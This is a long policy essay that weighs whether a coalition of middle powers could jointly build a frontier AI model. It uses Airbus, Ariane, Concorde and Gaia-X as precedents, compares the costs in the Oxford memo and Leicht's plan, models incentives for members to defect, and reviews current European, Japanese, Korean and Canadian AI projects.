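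| Who builds the aircraft | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit, no subsidy | Airbus's profit, subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a subsidy, Boeing commits to building. Airbus would then lose 5 by building and nothing by staying out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Suppose Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus now earns 5 if Boeing builds and 110 if it doesn't, so it will build in either case. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers paid 10, and Europe is 100 better off.

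The subsidy benefits Europe only if Boeing decides not to build. Suppose Boeing's experience lets it earn 5, instead of losing 5, when both companies build. Boeing then builds whether or not Airbus does. Airbus still reports a profit of 5, but taxpayers gave it 10, so Europe loses 5 overall. Europe also loses 5 in the original game if Washington gives Boeing a matching subsidy, because both companies then build.

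Europe must also make its promise before Boeing commits, and know the payoffs well enough to set the right subsidy. Krugman doubted that any government knows this much. He added that a subsidy draws skilled people and capital away from other industries, and that the prize of 100 exists only if other companies cannot enter the market. If the market can support four or five companies, competition passes the benefit of the subsidy on to customers. The economist Avinash Dixit summed up this objection as "Where's the rent?"

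The same objection applies to AI, where American and Chinese companies already compete and some publish their models. The American companies have also spent too much to leave the market just because a European or Asian coalition enters it. The entry game therefore provides a weak financial case for a joint model. But it leaves out insurance against a cut-off, and a coalition could reasonably accept a commercial loss if that insurance was worth more to it than the loss.

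### What economists found

*Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) compares the market for the A300 and its closest rival, the Boeing 767, with a simulated market without Airbus. In the simulation, each company pays $1.5 billion to develop its aircraft, and its production costs fall as it builds more of them. To match actual prices and market shares, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17.2% higher than Boeing's after each had built the same number of aircraft.

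Boeing entered the market despite the subsidy, and its 767 began service in 1982. But competition lowered prices. In the version of the model that Baldwin and Krugman consider more realistic, Boeing would have charged roughly a third more without Airbus. The table gives their results in millions of 1974 dollars, at a discount rate of 5%.

| Region | Customers' gain from Airbus's entry | Cost to taxpayers or Boeing | Net effect |
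|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,434 | 1,471 (European taxpayers) | −37 |
| United States | 2,298 | 5,277 (Boeing) | −2,979 |
| Rest of the world | 1,805 | – | +1,805 |

Europe almost broke even on Airbus, and its benefit came from cheaper aircraft rather than profits. It gained $587 million at a discount rate of 3% and lost $882 million at 10%. Countries that bought aircraft without paying any subsidy gained most clearly. A joint AI model that lowered prices would similarly help governments that had contributed nothing, so each government would have a reason to let others pay.

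The simulation covers only one pair of aircraft and predates the success of the A320. In 1995 the economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright studied Airbus's wider range and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that Europe had probably gained, mainly by taking profits from American manufacturers. Airlines gained little, they reasoned, because McDonnell Douglas would have given Boeing more competition if Airbus had not existed. Even on that view, the project paid off only over decades.

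### From Europa to Ariane

Europe's first joint rocket, Europa, failed because no one was in charge of the whole project. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) tried to build it in the 1960s. Britain made the first stage, France the second and Germany the third. Each government managed its own contractors, and ELDO's staff had little power to make the parts work together. The British stage usually worked, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The only launch of an improved version, Europa 2, failed on 5 November 1971, according to TerraDaily. The member governments had dropped the programme by the spring of 1973.

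France and Germany had planned to launch their Symphonie communications satellites on Europa 2 and now had to ask NASA to launch them. NASA did so in 1974 and 1975, but only after the two countries agreed to use the satellites for experimental and humanitarian purposes and not commercially. *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that this condition ended hopes of competing with Intelsat, the international satellite operator.

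France had wanted its own access to space from the outset. ESA's *The origins of Ariane* notes that a French minister had already proposed a European launcher in December 1972, when Britain was content to use American rockets and Germany seemed to be losing interest. The American condition helped France persuade the others, but ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* oversimplifies by calling it the impetus for a European rocket.

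Ten countries approved the new rocket, Ariane, on 31 July 1973. The deal gave each of the largest members a programme it wanted: Ariane for France, a laboratory for the American space shuttle for Germany, and a maritime communications satellite for Britain. France paid more than 60% of Ariane's cost and agreed to cover any large overrun. In return, the French space agency, CNES, managed the whole project. ESA replaced ELDO and its sister organisation for space science in 1975.

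Ariane's first stage was based on a design for Europa's planned successor, according to CNES's *Europa 2*. The rocket first flew in December 1979, and a new company, Arianespace, began selling launches the following year. Through the 1990s, Arianespace sold more than half of all commercial satellite launches, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

American mistakes helped Arianespace. NASA had planned to launch most satellites on the space shuttle and let production of ordinary rockets run down. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew, President Reagan ended most commercial launches on the shuttle. Arianespace had a working rocket when many satellite owners urgently needed one.

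### Geographic return and SpaceX

ESA persuades countries to contribute by promising their companies contracts roughly in proportion to what each country pays, a rule called geographic return. A small country can then defend its contribution at home as support for its own industry. But the rule means that project managers cannot always choose the best supplier, and several countries may build factories for the same work. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi said the rule fragmented supply chains and recommended phasing it out.

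Airbus also divided work among countries, but mostly according to what each company did well. Felix Kracht, its first production director, wanted each task done "once, and in a single place". Final assembly in Toulouse made up no more than 4% of the work on an A300, because the sections arrived with their equipment installed. The division has changed little since, so factories have been able to build up experience instead of competing again for work on each new aircraft.

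Geographic return mattered less while American launch companies were also slow and expensive. Then SpaceX began selling much cheaper launches on its Falcon 9 rocket. In December 2014 ESA's members chose a new rocket, Ariane 6, that was not reusable. A year later SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster after a launch to orbit, and in 2017 it reused one.

Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late. Ariane 5 had retired a year earlier, and the smaller Vega C had failed on its first commercial flight, as Dubois reported in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*. In 2023 Europe made three orbital launches, while SpaceX launched 96 Falcon rockets. ESA had to buy a Falcon 9 launch for its Euclid space telescope, and the European Union bought others for its navigation satellites. Europe again depended on an American launcher, fifty years after deciding to build Ariane to avoid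 that.

The joint programme was still valuable because it gave Europe its own rocket for most of those decades, and Europe has one again. But the programme took about ten years to develop a replacement for Ariane 5, while a faster competitor changed what customers expected. Frontier AI developers can change customers' expectations in a few months.

### Concorde

Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner on 29 November 1962. The treaty had no exit clause, largely because British ministers feared that France would leave. Two years later a new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft, but it stayed in the project after finding that France could sue for heavy damages in the International Court of Justice.

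The first official estimate of Concorde's development cost was about £150–170 million. By the mid-1970s Britain and France had spent more than £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Works in Progress puts the total at £16 billion in today's money, about ten times the cost of the Boeing 727. West Germany had declined to join because it doubted the economics.

Concorde met its technical goal. It carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours, at twice the speed of sound. Airlines at one point held options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and most of the others followed. Britain and France built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft. Only 14 entered regular service, seven each with British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time.

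The oil shock of 1973 made Concorde's fuel consumption much more expensive, but the aircraft already had two serious weaknesses. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land in the United States and many other countries, which ruled out most profitable routes. It also had to spread its costs over far fewer seats than a Boeing 747. A return ticket cost more than £10,000 in today's money. Airlines mostly wanted to carry more people more cheaply, which the A300 let them do.

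The Concorde treaty shows that binding commitments can do harm as well as good. It kept Britain in a project that could not make money. Britain was free to leave Airbus and did so just before Airbus's most important decisions, though a ban on leaving would have served it better. Because partners cannot know beforehand which kind of project they are joining, they need a way to check whether customers want the product before committing the largest sums.

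### Projects without a product

Some European projects failed before they had anything to sell. In 1973 French, Dutch and German companies formed Unidata to compete with IBM in large computers. No partner had the final say, each promoted its own designs, and the group collapsed within two years.

Gaia-X is a more recent example. French and German ministers presented it in 2020 as a way to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese cloud companies. Its founders set up an association to write rules and technical standards that would let customers move data between providers. Those standards could be useful, but the association did not sell a cloud service, and the project did not require any company to win customers from Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the association, and Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021. Between 2017 and 2022, European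 providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% to 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. Gaia-X probably had little effect on that decline.

### The conditions for catching up

*National and European Champions* (Seabright, 2005) noted that Airbus's success led many observers, particularly in France, to suggest using its model in other industries. Four conditions seem to have mattered most: an incumbent slow enough to catch, buyers for the first products, one organisation responsible for the result, and a lasting commitment to something customers wanted.

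| Project | Pace of the incumbents | First buyers | Who was responsible | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Slow | Two national airlines | Airbus Industrie | Lasted through years of losses |
| Europa | Slow | European governments | Nobody with enough authority | Faded after repeated failures |
| Ariane | Slow until the 2010s | European governments | CNES, then Arianespace | Strong, mainly from France |
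| Concorde | No established rival | Two national airlines | Two governments and their companies | Binding, to an unprofitable aircraft |
| Gaia-X | Fast | None, as it sold no service | An association | Voluntary |

Frontier AI clearly does not meet the condition that the incumbent be slow. Baldwin and Krugman put the life of a successful aircraft design at about twenty years, so the A300 was still competitive after 18 months with almost no sales. A frontier model that went unsold for 18 months would be obsolete. The A300 first flew commercially five years after its launch in 1969. At the growth rate assumed in the Oxford memo, the cost of a leading training run would rise about eightyfold over five years. Works in Progress argues that governments are better at supporting companies in established markets where technology changes slowly.

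AI followers have one advantage over Airbus, because they can learn a great deal from published research and open-weight models and can hire people who have already trained a frontier model. A late start is therefore less of a handicap than the aircraft comparison suggests. But copying helps followers stay within a few months of the leaders more than it helps them catch up.

Guaranteed buyers are the easiest condition to meet, because governments spend heavily on software. Brookings' proposal for binding public orders would give a developer data from real use and revenue that banks could lend against. Brookings would concentrate these orders on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where a trusted legal jurisdiction can matter more than price. However, an office can often replace an AI model within weeks, while an airline usually keeps an aircraft for decades. Captive customers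 can also hide a poor product, as Concorde's two airlines did for 27 years.

Putting one organisation in charge is possible but politically difficult. Governments can't divide a training run as neatly as they divided the A300 into wings, cockpit and fuselage. They might share out data centres instead, choosing sites for political reasons rather than for cheap power and quick construction. A joint developer would need the authority to choose its own chips, sites and staff, even if some of the countries paying for it got little work in return.

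The last condition is the hardest to judge. The European Union would struggle to commit for as long as Airbus needed, because changes to its long-term budget require unanimity. Brookings also notes that the EU's public commitment to large AI data centres fell between February 2025 and July 2026. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose frontier model is the right goal. If open models stay close to the best ones, a coalition could spend tens of billions on something its own companies do not need, as Britain and France did with Concorde. But if the leading states ration access to their best systems, the model could be worth the money even if it never made a profit.

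A coalition could limit that risk by guaranteeing funds for several years while leaving the developer free to change the product, as Béteille did when he made the A300 smaller. It would also have to agree in advance on what results would justify the next round of funding and how a member could leave without stopping the work.

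## What a joint frontier model would take

Two plans explain in some detail how middle powers could build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues published the Oxford memo in November 2025, and Leicht published *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable. The memo's largest projected cost is a $20.6 billion cluster of chips in 2028, whereas Leicht expects the whole project to need about $500 billion over four years. He expected some readers to treat his essay as a plan and others to take the price as proof that the project would never happen.

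### The case in the Oxford memo

Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers already have much of what they need but have not combined it. For compute, they count machines Europe runs or has planned, including Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and five data centres with at least 100,000 chips each. They expect these to be enough for frontier models for the next few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

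On talent, they point to Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. The partnership would try to bring researchers home with high salaries and the chance to build AI responsibly under public control. On data, they note that most training text is public. The expensive part is material that experts write or label, and members could share that cost and add records from their own governments and industries.

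They also see a market for reliable AI, because companies in high-value industries want to control their tools and trust the results before they use AI widely. Countries with strong courts and data protection could have an advantage in that market. But the memo doesn't identify a technique for making AI reliable that American companies lack, and many businesses are not waiting for one. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

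The memo compares a partnership with three other strategies.

| Strategy | Performance | Sovereignty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Vulnerable to a cut-off | Low at first, with lasting dependency |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Less dependent, but not independent | Low |
| Support national companies | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial, and may require foreign owners | High for each country |
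| Form a partnership | Frontier achievable | Stronger, with guaranteed access | Shared |

The comparison favours the partnership because it sets the known faults of existing strategies against the hoped-for results of a new one. It also gives the partnership full marks for sovereignty, even though the plan depends on American chips.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that matching American or Chinese spending is neither feasible nor necessary in the short term. The partnership could concentrate on general abilities such as reasoning and planning, leave applications to others and ignore short-term profit. Their evidence is that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral spent less and achieved results "below but comparable to frontier models". This shows that a company can follow the frontier cheaply, a strategy the memo itself rejects as inadequate, but not that it can reach the frontier cheaply.

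### Where $500 billion would go

Leicht proposes copying the methods and structure of an American AI company, because no other approach has produced a frontier model so far. If all went well, the project might release one about two years after its launch.

| Item | Billion dollars | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
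| Political support | 80 | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and compensation for people the project harms |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, and the company shares they would give up |
| Rented compute | 25 | Work before the new data centres open |
| Existing AI companies | 25 | Roughly half of the members' AI sector |
| Energy | 13 | Electricity, power plants and grid improvements |
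| American coding agents | 3 | AI programmers for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

He warns that his chip and data centre figures could be far off, and some of the smaller numbers look wrong. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at his stated salaries of $5–8 million a year, they would cost $3–5 billion. His $3 billion for electricity would run the finished data centres for only about a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Neither error would change the total much.

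The compute estimate matters far more. It works out at $92,000–100,000 per installed chip. Leicht estimated the number of chips by assuming that the project would need about as much compute as one major American developer had scheduled. Such schedules have since become public. Tully counts $630 billion in seven Anthropic compute contracts, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The contracts also cover computing for customers, and some may run beyond four years, but they suggest that Leicht's estimate is more likely too low than too high.

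He expected the project to save money because it would have few customers at first, but the saving may be modest. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

### What the members would pay

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would risk their ties with Washington. The table divides the cost evenly over four years and uses IMF forecasts of GDP for 2026.

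| Members | Combined GDP | Yearly cost of a $500 billion project | Yearly cost of a $600 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Canada and Australia | $27.4 trillion | 0.46% of GDP | 0.55% of GDP |
| The same plus Britain, Japan and South Korea | $38.3 trillion | 0.33% of GDP | 0.39% of GDP |

If the three likely founders paid in proportion to GDP, the EU would pay about $416 billion, Canada $45 billion and Australia $39 billion. Rich countries can afford such sums in an emergency. In 2025 Germany alone created a €500 billion infrastructure fund, though it will spend the money over twelve years. But the EU's common budget is only about 1% of its members' income, so funding the project would require increasing that budget by nearly half.

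Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be harder to get, American companies would be further ahead with their coding agents, and the US government would be more alert to what the project could do. Reed, who interviewed him, summarises this as about $100 billion for every six months. On that basis, the cost in December 2026 is about $600 billion.

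The Oxford memo's projections support a figure of about that size. They assume that the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9 times a year, or about 38% in six months, which would add $104–114 billion to Leicht's compute bill. This growth compounds, so a second delay would cost more than the first. In the interview, Leicht similarly expected the price to approach $1 trillion by the time governments had agreed to pay $600 billion.

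### Why the two plans differ so much

Most of the difference comes from what each plan counts. The memo's figure of $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 covers only the share of the chips' cost for the part of their working life that the run uses. A coalition without the chips must buy them outright. Abecassis and colleagues also leave out salaries and the cost of serving users, and they don't give a total budget for the partnership.

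Buying the leading cluster of each year from 2026 to 2029 would cost about $76 billion at the memo's rate of growth. Leicht's compute bill is nearly four times that because he also includes experiments, agents that write the project's code and more training after the main run. Anthropic's accounts support his higher estimate, since most of its $8.9 billion went on research and development. That six-month research and development spending was about four times the memo's projection of $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026.

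Abecassis and colleagues hope that new methods will reduce the need for compute. Leicht considers this a long shot, since a developer with more chips and researchers would probably find such a method first.

The two plans also define success differently. For Abecassis and colleagues, a partnership that missed the frontier would still have trained researchers, collected data and built useful computers. Leicht sees little point in coming second. If Washington restricts the best systems, a follower cannot study or copy them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument leaves out a weaker model's value as a reserve during a cut-off, but a government can already get most of that value from an open-weight model at far lower cost. The researchers, data and computers that the memo counts as benefits would justify a modest research programme better than a project costing hundreds of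 billions.

### American chips and coding agents

The project would need the US government's permission to buy its chips. Leicht doubts that officials who blocked exports of a frontier model would let allies buy the hardware to build one. Nvidia might lobby for the project, because it would rather have many customers than depend on a few. American officials might also expect the project to fail, and so not try to stop it until the chips had arrived.

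If they did try to stop it, members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, a plan he calls the "coercion shield". Its aim is modest, since the United States would only have to let Nvidia keep selling. But withholding lithography machines takes much longer to do damage than withholding chips. Withholding photoresist or memory would work faster, but these come mostly from Japan and South Korea, which are unlikely to join. Members would also use up leverage that could have gained them access to American models.

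A less obvious weakness is that the project would have to rent coding agents from the companies it was trying to catch. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber human workers at frontier developers in 2027. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. Leicht hopes that OpenAI or another company would sell access at a high price until the project had built its own agents. If suppliers cut off access in those first 18 months, the project's expensive researchers would have to work with much worse tools.

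Rented chips carry a similar risk. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute from SpaceX, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026). At that price, the project's $25 billion would pay for 20 months.

The United States could also respond outside AI, by imposing tariffs or reducing intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said no clever AI policy could prevent this and that members would need more power in general. European governments that rely on American protection against Russia might give up the project because of this threat, even if they had all the chips they needed.

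### Researchers and sites

Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from frontier developers, because they would bring methods that those companies keep secret. He calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". This approach may not work for much longer, because companies now share less information among their own teams. The memo's list of the 100 most-cited researchers is a poor guide to who could do this work. Citations reflect published research, and Abecassis and colleagues themselves note that leading developers rely mainly on trade secrets.

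The 3,000 ordinary technical staff would cost about $3.3 million each per year. Another $10 billion, or roughly $3 million per person, would replace the shares that new hires gave up. That may be too little now that Anthropic is going public at an expected value of $1.8–2 trillion (Tully). But employees who have sold their shares and no longer need the money may be more willing to join a public project.

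Every government that pays will probably want some of the work at home. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main sites than members, so that enough researchers work together. Leicht would spread staff over several cities and choose places where data centres can open quickly, but he accepts that the coalition may have to add some sites for political reasons. Carnegie estimates that opening a data centre in Germany takes 42 months, which would use up most of a four-year project. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months in 2022. Voters could see from their heating bills why those terminals mattered, but an AI project might look like a subsidy for a technology they fear.

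### When a member would leave

Washington would not have to defeat the whole coalition. It could offer one member data centres, chips or better access to American models in return for leaving. If a country that left would still benefit from the project's success, it would have reason to stay only if

*b* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *A*

Here *b* is the country's share of the benefit if the project succeeds, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without the country, and *A* is the value of the American offer.

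Suppose the project has a 30% chance of success, and success would be worth $2 trillion to the members. The expected benefit is then $600 billion, more than the original $500 billion cost. A member the size of Canada would pay about $45 billion and get 9% of the benefit, or $180 billion if the project succeeded. If its departure would lower the chance of success to 27%, staying would be worth only 3% of $180 billion, or $5.4 billion. Any offer worth more than that would persuade it to leave, even though the project is worthwhile for the members as a group.

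The result changes if countries that leave lose all the benefits. Staying would then be worth 30% of $180 billion, or $54 billion. The result also depends on whether the country has already paid its $45 billion.

| Smallest offer that would make the country leave | It would still benefit | It would lose all benefits |
|---|---|---|
| It has not paid yet | None needed | $9 billion |
| It has paid and cannot get a refund | $5.4 billion | $54 billion |

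These numbers are invented, but they show how much the coalition's rules could raise the price of a defection. Washington could still make generous offers, because it gives up little by exempting a country from export controls. Each departure would also make others more likely. After two departures like this one, the chance of success would be 24% and the expected benefit $480 billion. The remaining members would have reason to stop if they could still recover their money.

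The Netherlands would matter more to the project than its share of GDP suggests, because the coalition would need ASML to protect its chip supply. Since the project would suffer more if the Netherlands left than if Canada did, the Netherlands would have a stronger reason to stay, but Washington would also have a stronger reason to offer it a deal to leave.

### Money, shares and votes

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that members pay everything on the first day and never get it back. Parliaments would have to commit about 1.8% of a year's GDP before anyone knew whether the project could work. They would also have trouble stopping it if it failed, as Britain had with Concorde. The coalition could instead put the money into a fund that no member can withdraw from, and release it to the developer in stages as it meets technical targets. If the developer missed them, the unspent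 money would go to the members that had stayed.

Even with the money locked up, the project would still depend on governments to act. The Dutch government would have to block ASML's exports in a crisis, and German officials would have to connect data centres to the grid. A government that had paid in full could fail to do its part without formally leaving the project.

Leicht would also put the developer under public ownership, roughly as governments backed Airbus, and prevent members from withdrawing their shares early. Shares give members little reason to stay at the beginning. In the example, the Canadian-sized stake would be worth $18 billion if the project had a 10% chance of success, and $108 billion at 60%. Members would therefore be easiest to buy off in the first years, when the project most needed their chips, sites and political support.

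Countries would have a stronger reason to stay if leaving meant losing access to the model, but whether they would lose it depends on who holds the model. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. If it were published, countries that left would have the same model as everyone else. If the developer ran it from one country, that country's government could cut off the others, much as Washington did in June. Keeping a copy in every member state would prevent this, but a member that left could keep the latest version, and thieves would have more places to steal it from.

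Voting rules matter because a member that accepts an American offer could stay in the project and obstruct it. If every major decision needed unanimity, one such government could block them all. If votes were proportional to contributions and the EU voted as a bloc, the EU would have 83% of the votes, leaving Canada and Australia with no power. Requiring the EU to win the support of at least one other founder would give Canada and Australia some influence without letting either block a decision alone.

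Both plans would keep governments from running the research. Abecassis and colleagues recommend that governments oversee the project's leaders but leave them free to manage the work. Leicht would have each government appoint a senior "project czar", supported by a small expert team, to explain the government's limits to the developer and the developer's needs to the government. Countries outside the core could pay for somewhat less access than core members, but would not get full votes. His arrangement would keep routine decisions away from ministers, but he doesn't explain who would decide whether to release a dangerous model.

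guywj suggests that middle powers first use a coalition to bargain for access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. The bargaining would test whether members can resist separate offers before they commit $500 billion. But if it took a year and Reed's summary is right about the cost of delay, a later project would cost $200 billion more. Compared with starting immediately, trying leverage first would save money on average only if it had more than a 29% chance of making the project unnecessary. It would also give American companies a year to prepare for a cut-off of chipmaking supplies.

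## Joint and national AI projects under way

No group of middle powers has started anything on the scale of Leicht's $500 billion project. The projects governments and companies have launched are much smaller, and few aim to match the best American models.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory based on open science, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Its first funding round is worth more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research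 lab* reports that work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

The participating states also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing time a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the laboratory would have the equivalent of

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year.

That is nearly half the number of chips in Jupiter, the German supercomputer, but less than 0.5% of the 3 million in Leicht's estimate. It is generous by the standards of European public research. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open models for all the EU's official languages, announced a grant of just over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers.

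If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 100 million hours would amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 14 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. EFAI could therefore train one large model a year, but would have no computing time left for experiments, which use much of a frontier developer's compute. Many of Europe's public machines also have slower chips than the H100.

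The private money comes to €160 million a year. At the $3.3 million that Leicht budgets for each ordinary engineer, it would pay for about 55 engineers. A laboratory that lets its staff publish can probably hire for less, since some researchers care more about publishing than about shares.

EFAI's founders want it to work on ideas "beyond large language models" that would take too long for venture capital and need too much computing for a university. They do not describe it as a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic. A much more efficient kind of AI would help Europe more than a late copy of an American model. But if EFAI publishes its discoveries, American companies can read them too, and they have far more chips to develop them with. Europe would benefit most if the researchers stayed and founded companies there, which is one of EFAI's stated aims.

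The founders plan to run EFAI through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that several EU states can own together. This could give the laboratory a single responsible organisation, which Airbus had and Gaia-X lacked. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium.

### The gigafactory tender and EuroHPC

In July, the EU opened a tender for AI gigafactories, its term for large AI data centres. The tender covers four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That makes at least 600,000 chips if companies build all seven. Adding these sites to Europe's 19 existing public AI centres would more than double the total computing power, McNeil reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*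 (2026).

The planned budget looks small for 600,000 chips. Public and private money together would come to about €30 billion ($34 billion), but at Leicht's figure of $92,000–100,000 per installed chip, the chips would cost $55–60 billion. Companies would have to invest far more than the €20 billion the Commission hopes for, or the sites would need cheaper chips. Much of the public money is also uncertain. Open Future counts only about €1 billion of firm EU funding, which member states are expected to match, and any further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget.

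The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and other participating states buy supercomputers together, is running the tender. Companies will build and operate the sites, and EuroHPC and some of its member states will buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC will not own the machines. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists eighteen EU states that have signed up to buy this time jointly. The Netherlands and Luxembourg, both founders of EFAI, are not among them.

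Start-ups, universities, larger companies and public authorities will all use the gigafactories, so no single developer will get all 600,000 chips. The chips will also be spread over seven sites, which makes it harder to use them together for one training run.

The timetable has already slipped. In November EuroHPC extended the original deadline of 12 November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. According to non-binding slides on the Polish government's website, consortia would have up to 18 months to set up a site and another 12 to expand it, and a medium site could open with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. Brookings expected the first gigafactories around mid-2028, but a consortium that signed its contract in the summer of 2027 and used all 18 months would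 open its site at the end of 2028.

EuroHPC has 38 participating states and 14 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leading the Way in European Supercomputing*. The EU has 27 members, so the network already extends beyond it. Joining would let a country such as Canada work with European governments on computing without founding a new organisation, but it would not replace domestic machines. Canada is investing in its own public AI supercomputer, and Education News Canada (2026) reported in June that Simon Fraser and Queen's universities planned to apply for the programme together.

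### Noetra and the Korean programme

Japan has chosen a narrower goal. Noetra, a venture selected by the government's industrial technology agency, is developing models for robots and other machines that perceive and act in the physical world. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it, and Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among those taking part in the research. Brookings reports that its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a newer generation than Blackwell. Noetra aims to have a model that handles many types of data around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robotics around 2030.

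Japanese factories have data that American AI companies cannot find on the internet, such as sensor readings from machines just before they break down. Competing manufacturers will not want to share this data with one another. Brookings suggests federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. The raw data never leave the factory, although the parameter changes can sometimes reveal something about the data.

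South Korea is trying to stay closer to the leading general-purpose models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams of companies and universities for a national model programme, planning to drop the weakest in successive rounds. It set them a target of at least 95% of the leading models' performance. The target rises as those models improve, so a team can get better and still miss it. The competition gives companies a reason to hurry, but it divides the country's chips and researchers among several teams, at least in the early rounds.

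### Mistral and Cohere

France's Mistral is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. Mistral also runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, near Paris, and has begun to host other developers' models, which makes it partly a cloud company. Brookings points out that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, and considers it too small to prove that Europe can succeed through separate national companies.

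The day after EFAI's launch, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced projects by eight large European companies. Mistral and ASML plan to develop computing capacity in Europe, and Mistral will work with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency, which is promoting the projects, estimates that the eight companies' pledges could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035.

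Cohere, in Toronto, sells models to businesses and public bodies, many of which want to run them on their own servers. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for computing capacity. Cohere has concentrated on models that are cheap to run. Its Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, so a ministry could run it in its own server room.

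### How far behind the models are

Much of the evidence on how far these developers trail the leaders consists of counts, though scores on a common set of tests would be the best measure. Epoch AI added four South Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, according to the Korean science ministry. That is the same pace as in 2025, when the country had far fewer than the United States or China. A model can qualify because many researchers cite it or many people use it, so the count is a poor measure of how close the listed models are to the best. Brookings judges that Korean models do not yet match leading American and Chinese ones.

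McNeil reports that Mistral has not kept pace with American companies or with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Hugging Face put the best open models, most of them Chinese, two to five months behind the best closed ones. If both are right, Mistral is more than that far behind the best closed models. This rough estimate may underrate Mistral's smaller or more specialised models, and it does not cover Cohere, whose customers often care more about where a model runs than about its rank.

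### What the projects are for

Only a few of the projects openly aim at the frontier. In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC opened a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap in high-end AI. South Korea's 95% target also counts, although it commits the country only to staying close behind the leaders.

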